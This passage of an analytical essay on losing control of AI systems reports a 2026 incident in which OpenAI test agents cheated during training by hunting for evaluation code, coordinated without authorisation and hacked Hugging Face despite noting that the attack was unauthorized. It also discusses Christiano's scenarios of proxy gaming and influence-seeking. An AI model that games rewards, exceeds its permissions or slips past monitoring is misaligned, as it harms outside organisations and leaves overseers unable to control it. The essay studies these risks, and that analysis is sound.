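This was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because OpenAI stopped the agents without extreme cost. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a deviation. It comes much closer to the code of practice's wording, since OpenAI could hardly direct agents whose activities it did not know about. OpenAI did lose control for about a week by the definition used in the five premises, because its agents had already broken into another company by the time it could correct them.

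It also makes part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* look dated. The report said in February that models showing such behaviour in laboratories typically failed in basic ways or were caught. Five months later, agents coordinated outside the laboratory for days before their developer caught them.

### How much of this came from hidden signals

The clearest unanticipated signal in July was the presence of other agents. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service where each could find traces of what others had done. Layzell's evolved circuits similarly picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

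OpenAI says training may also have contributed to what happened in July. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more common. Some of this cheating earned rewards, which strengthened it. If it did contribute to the events in July, it is a real case of the second premise, because training strengthened whatever worked, and some evidence for the fourth, because the tendency carried over to a new setting. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI thinks this began when agents generalised from other tasks in which they were allowed to work together.

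Other causes had little to do with hidden signals, and an engineer could have predicted trouble from their combination without any theory of black boxes. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, connected the shared service to the internet and given some agents enormous amounts of computing time. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a problem seemed impossible.

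No imperceptible signal seems to have played a part. The agents often wrote down what they were doing in plain English, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead. Any reader would have understood that note, but the monitoring did not alert the people running the tests. The attack is therefore better evidence for the fifth premise, that people may not notice in time, than for the first, that they cannot understand what a system is doing.

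Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

OpenAI locked away the main model's parameters, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs and postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It also promised stricter isolation, less internet access, earlier alignment checks and much more monitoring of chains of thought. The extra monitoring would probably have helped in July, but it may help less with Astra, which is harder to monitor.

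The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, mostly examined a single week of activity, and had to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts using AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted in it any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it.

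### Losing control gradually

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the story of the diamond in the vault, described a loss of control that would be slower and harder to notice than a sudden attack. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. Reported crimes, for example, are easier to count than all crimes, and satisfied customers are easier to count than customers a company has helped. As systems get better at improving these numbers, the numbers may become less accurate measures of what people care about.

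Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which residents report 800, and it uses a system to allocate patrols so that reports fall. The system learns that people in certain districts stop calling if officers arrive late. Reports drop to 500, while burglaries rise to 1,100. The city's chart shows that reports fell by more than a third, so the mayor extends the programme.

The city has lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense because it can no longer reliably achieve its goal of having fewer burglaries, even though nobody has hidden anything from the mayor and the system has not resisted anyone. The city also checks whether the system works by using the same number the system has learned to lower, so the system appears to be working when it is failing.

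The city could quickly expose the problem by surveying residents about burglaries they had not reported. Christiano worries that exposing such problems becomes harder as the world grows more complicated and people rely more on AI systems to tell them what is going on. If the survey became the new target, a capable system might find a way to influence that too. Each correction would fix a visible problem but leave less visible ones in place.

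He also described a more abrupt ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because seeking influence often helps a system score well. They could behave usefully for years while society came to depend on them. Then a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, might cause many automated systems to fail at once, and people might be unable to recover without them. This scenario combines authority, shared errors and dependence, three of the conditions above.

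The evidence for the gradual route is indirect. The studies of tumour detection and of uncorrected AI suggestions show that people can lose skills and vigilance, but a 6% drop in one skill is far less than a whole society losing the ability to correct its machines. Uuk and colleagues left passive routes out of their assessment, so their verdict does not cover this one. Older technologies also made people dependent without ending human control. Few people could feed themselves without electricity and lorries, yet governments still regulate both.

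### The case for ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on that kind of comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. That gives people time to find and fix problems. They also think control can take many forms besides understanding a model's internals or giving it the right goals. Engineers can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong.

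They think a system's bad goals would usually become apparent before it could do much damage. A business will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. A company whose products injure people also faces lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. They argue that the self-driving car industry works this way, since companies with poor safety records have had to shut down their programmes.

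The July attack gives them some support. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it within days, and OpenAI then regained control with standard security work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails OpenAI uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Pomerleau's hand on the wheel was also an ordinary safeguard, and it worked even though he did not know what the network was responding to.

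But OpenAI already had those guardrails and was not using them in its tests. Ordinary safeguards protect people only if someone pays for them and switches them on, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards and use them less. Slow adoption would not have helped either, because the main model behind the attack was an internal model that no customer had ever used.

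Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic about the long run. They argue that economic and military pressure will lead people to give AI systems more and more access and permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or a plain malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They give no probabilities, and the claim that something will happen eventually is hard to test. Their remedies are much like Narayanan and Kapoor's: give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor it closely and have an emergency plan. The two groups disagree mostly about whether people will keep applying such measures when doing so is expensive.

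Hidden signals also make it less useful to require a system to prove itself before people trust it. A system that relies on a hospital's equipment or responds to signs of a test can build up an excellent record and then behave differently when people depend on it.

Liability has a similar weakness, because the people harmed have to know about the harm and be able to trace it to the system. When an intruder got onto Hugging Face's servers, the company had engineers who could trace the intrusion. A patient wrongly sent home because of a model's error may know only that the pneumonia got worse, and the 6 cases at each of 1,000 hospitals may never reach a court.
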